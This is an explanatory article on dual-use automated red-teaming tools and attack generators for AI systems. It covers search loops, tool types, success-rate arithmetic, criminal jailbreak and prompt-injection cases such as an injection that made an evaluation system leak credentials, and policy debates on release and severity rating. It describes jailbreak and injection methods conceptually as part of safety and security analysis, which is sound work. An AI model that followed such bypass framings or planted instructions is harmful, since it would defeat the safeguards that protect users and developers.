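# Dual use of automated red-teaming tools and attack generators

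## What attack generators are and why they serve both sides

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another AI model, to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The attack generator is the part of the software that produces new inputs rather than replaying a fixed list. Developers run these tools to find weaknesses before anyone else does. An outsider who obtains a tool or its findings can use them to attack the same systems, which is why people in the field call these tools dual-use.

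Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to learn how well its defenses work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares it to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. The bank first has to decide which kind of attacker the team should imitate, because the team would need lockpicks to act as burglars but personnel files to act as people who talk their way in.

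For an AI example, take a museum chatbot that helps visitors with a treasure hunt and has orders not to give away the answers. Staff who try to coax the answers out of it before opening day are red-teaming. Suppose one of them succeeds by asking for a short play in which a guard reads the answers aloud. That request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Now suppose the chatbot also reads visitors' reviews, and a prankster's review includes a line telling any AI to praise the gift shop's blue mugs. If the chatbot starts praising the mugs, that line is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material an AI system reads so that the system acts against its user's or developer's wishes. Usage varies a little. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls the planted kind "indirect" and also uses "direct" injection for a user's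 own message that tries to override the developer's instructions.

### The search loop

Most attack generators run a similar loop. The operator sets a goal, such as getting the answer to question seven of the treasure hunt. An attacker proposes an input, the target (the model or product under attack) responds, and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker revises the input and tries again until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes the original request and the target's response and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

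Designs differ most in the revision step. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), the tool keeps the target's session open after a failed attempt and has the target criticize that attempt. Only the criticism goes to a separate attacker, which combines it with the history of earlier attempts and writes the next one. The same loop covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. The only difference is whether the input goes into the user's message or into a document the target will read. When the target is an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a file system, the operator also has to specify which parts of its environment the attacker may write to. The judge in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) then examines both the state of the environment after the attempt and the record of what the agent did.

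A weak judge makes every later result less reliable, because the attacker will learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found that over half of the evaluation tools among them used AI scorers. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and the documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an early standard test for comparing these methods, showed that when a judge works by matching strings, letting the target write a longer or shorter answer can change the measured success rate by up to 30%.

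### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools are libraries of stored probes. A probe is a reusable test input or template for one known weakness, and the tool sends its probes to the target and counts the failures. CSET's typical example is NVIDIA's garak, which, like PyRIT and Promptfoo, is an open-source framework that stores known techniques. The industry consortium MLCommons also built its benchmark on known techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) tested eight open-weight systems (models whose weights anyone can download) with 264 hazardous requests, first asked plainly and then with jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. One possible reason is that those systems refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever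 it asks for. Fixed probes generally have this weakness, because a developer can train a system against the known attacks and leave it open to unknown ones.

Attack generators use scripted search to produce inputs that nobody wrote beforehand. In the survey *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) divide such a tool into a space of candidate inputs, a goal that determines when the search stops, and an operation that turns one candidate into the next. The operation may be a rewrite by a language model, a genetic algorithm that recombines earlier candidates, or a calculation on the target's internals. The calculation needs the model's weights ("white-box" access), so it can run directly on open-weight models, but someone attacking a closed model can only send prompts and read the responses ("black-box" access). A person fixes the procedure in advance, even when a language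 model does the rewriting. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 automated methods on 33 models and defences and found no attack that worked against every target and no defence that stopped every attack.

A third kind of tool uses a model trained to attack. Training rewards the model when its attacks succeed, so the skill is stored in its weights and the operator no longer has to specify a procedure. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together, so the attacker's target keeps improving. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies the same idea at a far larger scale.

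The newest tools are agents that choose the attack methods or write them. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) describes AutoRedTeamer, a 2025 system in which one agent finds attacks in published papers and implements them, and a second combines them into tests. The security firm Dreadnode built an agent that takes a goal in plain language and picks the attacks itself. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. That run covered a small part of the framework and targeted a mid-size model from April 2025, and a full assessment takes days.

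In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent writes the program that searches for attack texts, rather than writing the texts itself. It tests each version of the program under a fixed computing budget and uses the results to improve the next. One target was an open-weight filter from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 weapons-related requests not used during development, the best agent-written program got 80% past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The agents mostly recombined published methods and tuned their settings rather than inventing new ones.

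The kinds overlap. *JailbreakSkill* (2026), for instance, keeps a library of rewriting techniques, ranks them by how often each has worked for a given type of request, and then develops the library further on the requests where those techniques failed.

### What a run leaves behind

Someone who wants to reuse a red-teaming run may not need the tool itself. A run can leave behind several outputs, each useful to a different group.

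- Attack texts are the finished inputs. A developer can replay them after every update to check that a repair still holds, or train on them. Anyone who can paste text into a chat window can use them too, for as long as the target stays unrepaired.
- Templates and written principles are more general, and they last longer. Some search tools put successful prompts back into their template library for the next run, as Lin and colleagues note. *SIR* (2026), a tool that attacks agents operating a computer, produces principles in plain language that carry over between tasks and models. Its own ethics statement grants that these could reduce the effort of developing malicious attacks.
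- Code needs someone who can run it, and often rented hardware. It then works on targets that did not exist when its makers wrote it. Other agents can build on it as well.
- Trained weights hold the attacking skill itself. Whoever has the file can skip the training, which is the expensive part, and start attacking.
- Logs pair each input with the target's response. A developer needs them to work out what went wrong. But a log of successful attacks also contains the harmful answers, and a person who wanted those answers no longer needs a jailbreak, or even a model. *AMT-X* (2026) keeps its judged transcripts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics under access control for this reason, and its makers undertake not to publish verbatim transcripts that contain complete harmful answers.

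Even the scores carry some information, since a table of success rates by system and topic tells an attacker where to begin.

### Repeated attempts

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack works. The two can be very far apart. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

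1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 2%, a hundred attempts give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The odds pass one half at the 35th attempt. So one tool on one target can honestly produce a rate of 2% per attempt and 87% per scenario, and a bare percentage means little. (Help Net Security gives 85% for the Llama Scout run without saying whether that counts attacks or goals.)

Real attempts are not independent in this way, and the departures pull in different directions.

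Requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests in a test set succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after a hundred attempts on each request the attacker has broken only about 49% of them. Using one average p for a mixed set always overstates the effect of repetition. Feng and colleagues therefore give each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. At α = 0.4, a value from one of their simulations, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share by a factor of only about 2.5. Under the simple formula with a 2% success rate, the unbroken share would fall from 13% after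 100 attempts to almost zero after 1,000.

Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with a mean absolute error of 1.66 (the paper's introduction has 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than another method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

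Repeated attempts are not always independent. A target set to give its single most likely answer will answer the same input the same way every time, so a hundred attempts count as one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by counting the distinct responses. An attacker that learns from failure breaks independence in the other direction, because its later attempts are better than its first. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, one attacker model succeeded in more scenarios when it could refine its attack in sequence than when it made separate attempts.

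Repetition also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly reports success 2% of the time, the same arithmetic gives an 87% chance of at least one false success in a hundred attempts. This seems to be a problem in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that repeatedly sent unmodified requests, with no jailbreak. A check that looked only for refusal phrases counted success on 100% of the goals, a stricter AI judge on 50%, and an informal reading by hand on about 42%. At least half of the apparent successes were therefore false, though the remaining rate is still surprisingly high for undisguised requests.

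All of this assumes that one success is enough. If someone needs the attack to work on all k attempts, the probability is p^k, the measure that *The Great Pretender* (2026) develops. An attack that works 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

### One tool, two users

For many purposes, an attacker needs only one success. Someone seeking forbidden instructions can discard ninety-nine refusals and keep the hundredth answer. The developer's position is much harder because they have to worry about every input anyone might send, and automation lets attackers make many attempts with little effort.

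The developer also has advantages, since it can run the tool before launch, with full access to the model and no risk of being cut off, and fix what it finds. *SecPO* (2026) puts an attacker and a judge inside the training process, so that a model learns to resist injections aimed at its current weaknesses. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against automated attacks and achieved the best resistance then recorded to one leading search method. These fixes may still be narrower than they look because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, models trained on a limited set of attacks can overfit to those patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

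The makers of open tools usually defend publication by arguing that withholding the tools would help attackers. *AVISE* (2026), an open framework for testing AI systems, argues that security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated tools. *Claudini* similarly argues that the vulnerabilities exist regardless and that silence helps only the attackers who would find them anyway. Its own experiments complicate the argument, because they show that a collection of published code greatly helps whoever builds the next tool, whether attacker or defender. Its agents did far better with a library of 33 published attack methods than with a single method and an internet connection. The best error score on the optimisation task fell from 2.12 to 0.12 for one agent and from 6.03 to 1.06 for another. In *Claudini*'s favour, its attacks need the target's weights, which limits their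 direct use against closed products.

It is also hard to sort tools into offensive and defensive ones. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) counted 60 of 113 applied security systems (53.1%) with capabilities that were directly offensive or broadly dual-use. Their count covers agents that break into computer networks and software as well as tools aimed at AI models, so it describes the wider field more than attack generators themselves. Maple and colleagues more usefully ask whether each piece of information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit one.

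The value of a repair depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If a developer cuts the success rate per attempt from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls from 87% to 18% under the simple formula. An attacker who can make a thousand attempts still has an 86% chance. A company that serves its model from its own computers can watch for that many attempts and close the account. With an open-weight model, the attacker runs their own copy, so nobody counts the attempts, and the developer cannot patch copies already downloaded.

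## How attackers have used tools built for defenders

Penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owner's permission to find weak points, were publishing attack tools decades before there were chatbots to attack. Makers of AI red-teaming tools often appeal to this history. *garak* (2024), which introduced NVIDIA's probe library, compares the library to Metasploit, the best-known collection of network attacks. Garak's makers accept that releasing it may at first help malicious users, but they expect a safer ecosystem overall if people report the weaknesses they find.

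### Three network tools

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the machines on a network for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Network administrators adopted it. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins by unskilled intruders, but no such wave was apparent. SATAN only pointed out weaknesses, though, and an intruder still had to know how to exploit them.

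Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, is an open-source collection of exploits, pieces of code that use a weakness to get into a system. It became a standard tool for penetration testers, but criminals use it too. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls early in 2026 had written plans for using Meterpreter, the Metasploit component that controls a machine after a break-in. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing, still defends open tools of this sort, arguing that many small and medium-sized organizations cannot afford enough security testing and that automation lets them find weaknesses before attackers do.

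Cobalt Strike has been sold commercially since 2012. It lets testers imitate an intruder who has already broken in and wants to stay, and ransomware gangs need the same capabilities. Sellers of such products often vet buyers, but criminals got around this by using cracked copies. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra (which owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (through which health organizations share threat information) obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running unlicensed copies. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years.

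That would be a large effect for a measure taken after the tool had leaked. But the figure is Fortra's own count, and fewer copies of one product need not mean fewer attacks. Free alternatives such as Sliver, Mythic and Havoc do much the same job, and Fortra's figures don't include attackers who switch to them.

It is hard to say how many attacks any of these tools caused. Attackers and people who publish exploits both prefer serious flaws in widely used software, so flaws with public exploits would be attacked more often even if nobody copied the exploits. Defenders also learn what to look for from a published exploit, which makes later attacks easier to count. A fair test would compare similar flaws with and without public exploits, tracking attacks on both from before publication.

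### Reasons for and against release

Happe and Cito (2025) knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source penetration-testing tools. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, they therefore looked at how researchers justified a newer kind of tool, in which a language model carries out the penetration test. Of the 16 papers they reviewed, which described 15 prototypes, ten released their full code, three printed example prompts without code, and three released neither.

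Most of the researchers had thought about misuse. Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some mention of ethics, although only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common reason for publishing, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare. In 20% of cases, the researchers said the prototype was not yet sophisticated enough for real attacks. Fewer cited existing tools, evidence that attackers were already using language models, or the value of transparency.

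The "not good enough yet" argument did not always fit the papers' own results. One system, Incalmo, fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and partially succeeded in 9, yet the paper's ethics section said that harm would be limited because the tool had only five exploits. More than half of the papers described a sandbox as a precaution, but Happe and Cito point out that a sandbox typically protects the researchers' own infrastructure. It does not protect people whom others might attack with the released code.

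The three papers that released neither code nor prompts came from one group, which judged that the downsides of a public release outweighed the benefits. The paper on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, argues instead for release, because other scientists need to inspect the code to reproduce the results and can then build on the work. An older argument is that restrictions mostly hurt people who obey them, since criminals can buy equivalent tools on black markets. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking tools that came out of research, urges researchers to publish their software as open source "without exception".

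Happe and Cito favored releasing language-model agents. They thought an exploit for one particular flaw should be withheld until the vendor has had a chance to fix it, but they considered these agents general tools for a whole class of attacks. Such tools have no single vendor to wait for, and the security industry has long published them openly. Because an autonomous agent can do more damage, they wanted a human to approve its dangerous steps, which they thought was better than keeping the tool secret.

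A year later, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argued in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the "not good enough yet" defense had weakened, because a tool of this kind can improve after its makers have finished with it. An operator can make the same code more dangerous by replacing its language model with a newer one. The success rate of the research prototype cochise reportedly improved 16- to 25-fold with the models that appeared from about November 2025. Metasploit, by contrast, could do only what its curated modules allowed, so its makers had a much better idea of what they were releasing.

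The 2026 paper also concedes that human approval protects against accidents but not against criminals, who can approve attacks on people who never consented. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) considers restricting such tools to test environments but notes that anyone with the source code could remove the restriction. Happe and colleagues do not call for secrecy, but they think the situation justifies discussing proportionate limits on access, at least until defenders are better prepared.

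### AI tools that break into networks

Attackers now use AI penetration-testing tools, though the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others. These tools use AI to attack computer networks, whereas the attack generators described earlier attack AI systems themselves. They are still the closest recent precedent, since most of them began as open projects for security testers.

HexStrike AI connects language models to many existing security tools. The security firm Check Point found users of dark-web forums discussing it within hours of its release in 2025. They wanted to use it against newly disclosed flaws and claimed that it cut exploitation time from days to under ten minutes. The Hacker News (2025), citing the same research, reported that some users claimed to have exploited three flaws in Citrix products and were offering apparently vulnerable machines to others. These claims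 come only from the forum users, who had something to sell. Attackers also rush to exploit new Citrix flaws without AI, so speed alone does not show that HexStrike made the difference.

The firewall campaign is much better documented. AWS reports that a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Owners had left the management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second authentication factor. The attacker got in by trying common passwords at scale, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls, and then used at least two commercial AI services to help write scripts, plan attacks and suggest next steps inside the victims' networks.

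Assured Intelligence (2026) reports that the attacker in this campaign was using HexStrike, a public security tool, in December 2025 and had moved to a custom system called ARXON within eight weeks. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* adds that one of the attacker's servers was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that ties together more than 100 security tools, and that the same server had been in contact with the FortiGate devices under attack. How much CyberStrikeAI contributed to the campaign is unclear. But the attacker's move from HexStrike to a custom-built replacement suggests that a released tool can serve as a working example even for people who soon stop using it, an effect that download counts would miss.

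The attacker's AI-generated plans also cited academic research on offensive AI agents. Such direct references to published research are rare in criminals' files. Even with this material, the attacker lacked the skill to compile custom exploits or debug failed ones. AWS found that the attacks failed repeatedly against patched systems and closed ports, and the attacker usually moved on to easier victims.

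Team Cymru saw 21 servers running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, and predicted faster adoption by attackers. Only the server from the firewall campaign had a reported link to attacks. The others may have belonged to criminals, legitimate testers or people trying out a new project, and a scan that detects the software does not show who is running it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic labels GTG-50020, ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against a target's live web applications. The platform's agents looked for several kinds of weakness without supervision and exploited what they found. Anthropic does not name the platform. Elsewhere in the report, it cites PentAGI, a public framework, as an example of software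 that gives anyone much of the tooling a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. Happe and colleagues describe a July 2026 case in which someone used an open-source agent framework to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in criminal use

Criminals have traded jailbreaks for commercial models since at least early 2025. That February, a user of BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data, posted a version of xAI's Grok that would produce malicious content. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) describes it as a wrapper that added custom instructions to the ordinary Grok model. By June 2026, ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, was finding jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly every other major model offered on Telegram. It found none there for Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, but Fable 5 had only become public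 that month. An offer is also weak evidence that a jailbreak works, since buyers in this market have nowhere to complain if it doesn't.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, gives the fullest account. It follows the posts of a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. In March 2026 Trim published a guide with six named techniques for getting past the safeguards of Claude Opus, and claimed that one of them worked 90% of the time. If Claude still refused, readers could switch to other models or rent a server, at about $3 an hour, to run an open-weight model with its restrictions removed. On 21 June Trim advertised AI Pentest Checker, a product that combined Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model GLM-5 with fourteen ordinary security tools. Trim claimed it would scan a website and write a report in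 under ten minutes, and offered the first fifty testers a free trial.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to 31 March, while Maor dates it to 13 March. The bigger limitation is that nearly all the evidence comes from Trim's own posts. Another forum member vouched for the techniques, but Cato names no victims and reports no test of the product. Cato also calls Trim the leading edge of a broader trend, but one seller's advertising cannot establish a trend. The case does show that a criminal saw a market for jailbreaks bundled with defenders' tools, and that those tools were freely available. One of the fourteen tools was Nuclei, an open-source scanner that the firewall attacker also used.

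Nothing in either account suggests that Trim used an attack generator. The six techniques read like the work of someone who had spent a long time talking to the model. Much criminal jailbreaking probably doesn't involve an attack generator either, because manual methods like these take little effort and still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, again without naming any tool. They also describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in two of four leading models.

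There is clearer evidence that criminals have used prompt injection. GTG-50020 planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated evaluation system would process, and the system disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers. The group then used those keys to run further attacks at the vendor's expense. It then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing the method that had worked with slight changes for each target. Its stated aim was access to an unreleased Claude model, which Anthropic says the group never got.

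This is close to what a red-teaming tool does when it replays a successful attack against a list of targets. The account of the case mentions no published attack generator, but a group with capable agents may not need one. The case suggests that an injection that works on one AI product is worth trying on its competitors, and that criminals can do this faster than thirty companies can warn each other.

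### Why the record is incomplete

As far as the accounts show, none of the incidents above involved garak, Microsoft's PyRIT or an attack algorithm from a published jailbreak paper. Criminals may still be using these tools, and investigators would often have no way of knowing.

The firewall campaign was discovered because the attacker stored plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker would have left much less evidence. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but its report covers the most notable and novel cases, which Anthropic describes as not typical. If someone uses a private copy of an open-weight model to search for attacks, the search never appears in any provider's logs. The resulting text may later reach a commercial product, where it looks like any other message and nothing identifies the program that wrote it. CyberStrikeAI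 was easier to find because its servers returned the software's name to anyone who scanned them.

Investigators who find a tool may still learn little from it. AWS warns that the programs used in the firewall campaign are common among professional testers, so their presence alone does not indicate a break-in. Similarly, a provider that receives a burst of garak's stored probes could be dealing with a customer checking a new product or an attacker looking for a way in.

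When investigators rarely identify and publicly name the tool an attacker used, a lack of public reports is weak evidence that criminals aren't using these tools. Suppose investigators name the tool in one case out of twenty, an invented figure, and that the cases are independent. The probability that twenty separate criminal uses would leave no public record is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. The true rate of identification could well be lower than one in twenty. But if criminals were using these tools in thousands of cases, somebody would probably have noticed by now.

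Attackers may also be saving their best methods. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument with a simple model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and block, so an attacker may prefer to wait for a more capable AI model that can do more valuable work. The risk of waiting is that someone else may find the same jailbreak in the meantime.

Let h be the half-life of an unused jailbreak in months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Let τ be the time in which the capability of models doubles. The model assumes that each doubling adds one more unit of value to a successful misuse. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

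U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and the best waiting time is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

If τ is 4.3 months, the essay's figure for the recent pace of progress, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life below about three months does best to use it immediately. If the half-life is a year, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. The jailbreak then has only a 47% chance of still working, but the expected payoff is 1.9 times that of using it on the first day. If many attackers reason like this, the attacks seen today are weaker than those attackers already have, and developers who judge their safeguards by observed attacks will be too optimistic.

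The essay has no data on what attackers do, and its model leaves out most reasons to act now. It ignores the need for money this month and assumes a jailbreak is used only once, although a careful attacker could use it sparingly for years. The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. The essay cites a median survival time of about five years for secret software flaws, and under the formula a jailbreak with that half-life would be worth holding for almost seven years. Few criminals plan that far ahead. A well-funded intelligence service might, and according to the essay it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks.

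Trim gave away six techniques to build a reputation on a new forum, despite claiming to depend on them for income. Criminals who sell to other criminals have to advertise, so they are easier to study than those who keep a working attack to themselves.

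## Estimating what a tool adds for an attacker

Since so few criminal uses come to light, a team that has built an attack generator can't judge from past incidents how much harm the generator would do. The team has to estimate its marginal uplift, which is what attackers could do with it beyond what they could do already. If an attacker would succeed with probability q₀ without the generator and q₁ with it, the uplift is q₁ − q₀. The team can get some idea of q₁ by running the generator itself. q₀ is harder to estimate because it depends on attackers' skills and on the other tools and models they have.

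### Who gains when researchers publish

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It covers AI research in general and was written soon after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they already have the knowledge or would soon discover it, and nothing if they can't use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a published method but not to have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

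Suppose 1,000 novices, 100 competent programmers and 5 expert groups want to jailbreak a product (all numbers here are invented). Without an attack generator, their chances of success are 0%, 5% and 90%, respectively. If the generator's makers publish its code, which the novices can't run, the chances become 0%, 40% and 92%. The expected number of successful attackers rises by 35 among the programmers and by 0.1 among the experts. If the makers then release a simple web interface that gives each novice a 10% chance, the expected number rises by another 100. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly expected code to matter most to less capable attackers, since capable ones could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights to matter most to people who can't afford the training.

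Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, if it leads more people to work on a fix, and if a fix exists that can reach everyone who needs it. Software bugs do well by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with research from 2003 showing that, in buildings where one master key opens every door, someone with an ordinary key could work out the master key. No cheap fix existed, because owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

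Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would be closer to the locks. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detection software may not help much either. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers filtered out the articles that a detector recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Large defenders such as Facebook may also gain less from publication, because they employ many AI researchers who might well have discovered the method themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count the wider benefits of open science.

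Jailbreaks fall between these two groups. A developer that hosts the target model can block a reported jailbreak for every user at once, much as a website owner fixes a bug. But the fix may cover only that jailbreak and close variants. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, so attackers will always be able to find inputs on the wrong side of it. A single jailbreak of a hosted product is therefore fairly similar to a software bug, but an attack generator is more like the master-key research, because no single patch stops everything it will produce.

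### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a disagreement over how much a jailbreak added took one of the most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who narrowly got past them would still be unlikely to get anything dangerous.

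Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a red-teaming exercise as a request to repair code. The model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to CNAS, US officials received reports within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model.

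On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says no one had used such powers to restrict an AI model before. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to its clients, warned other developers that they might now need ways to check users' nationality.

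Anthropic and the US administration described the jailbreak very differently. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, it issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration described the source of the report, but not how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker.

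Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. For these tasks, q₀ was already close to 1, so the jailbreak could add almost nothing.

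This was the right comparison, but it came from the company whose product was offline and covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A bypass that produces ordinary findings in one codebase might produce better ones in another. Testing this means using the bypass to look for flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos but does not describe such a search.

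Some outside commentators thought the government had overreacted. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, linked to Anthropic's statement with the comment "Well this is nuts". Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the US response outsized, though it admitted knowing few of the specifics. It was also wary of Anthropic, which it saw as trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

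Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then, so we can't tell from the decision whether officials ever accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

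### Scales for rating a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no common way of describing how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It outlined the idea on 30 June, along with a new channel for reporting jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers hacking only. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

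- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. If someone needs expertise to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones, the score is lower.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
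- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance when the developer does not expect to have a fix soon or when the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, however, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to find and use.

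The rule makes sense if the scores are roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic intends the levels to be. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, and the harm from a jailbreak is roughly what each use adds times the number of uses. If each use adds nothing, that product is zero, but the sum of the scores could still be high.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is CJS-0, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

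The jailbreak Amazon found would also be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account of it, so Anthropic had an obvious interest in this kind of rule. But Amazon was one of Anthropic's partners in the project.

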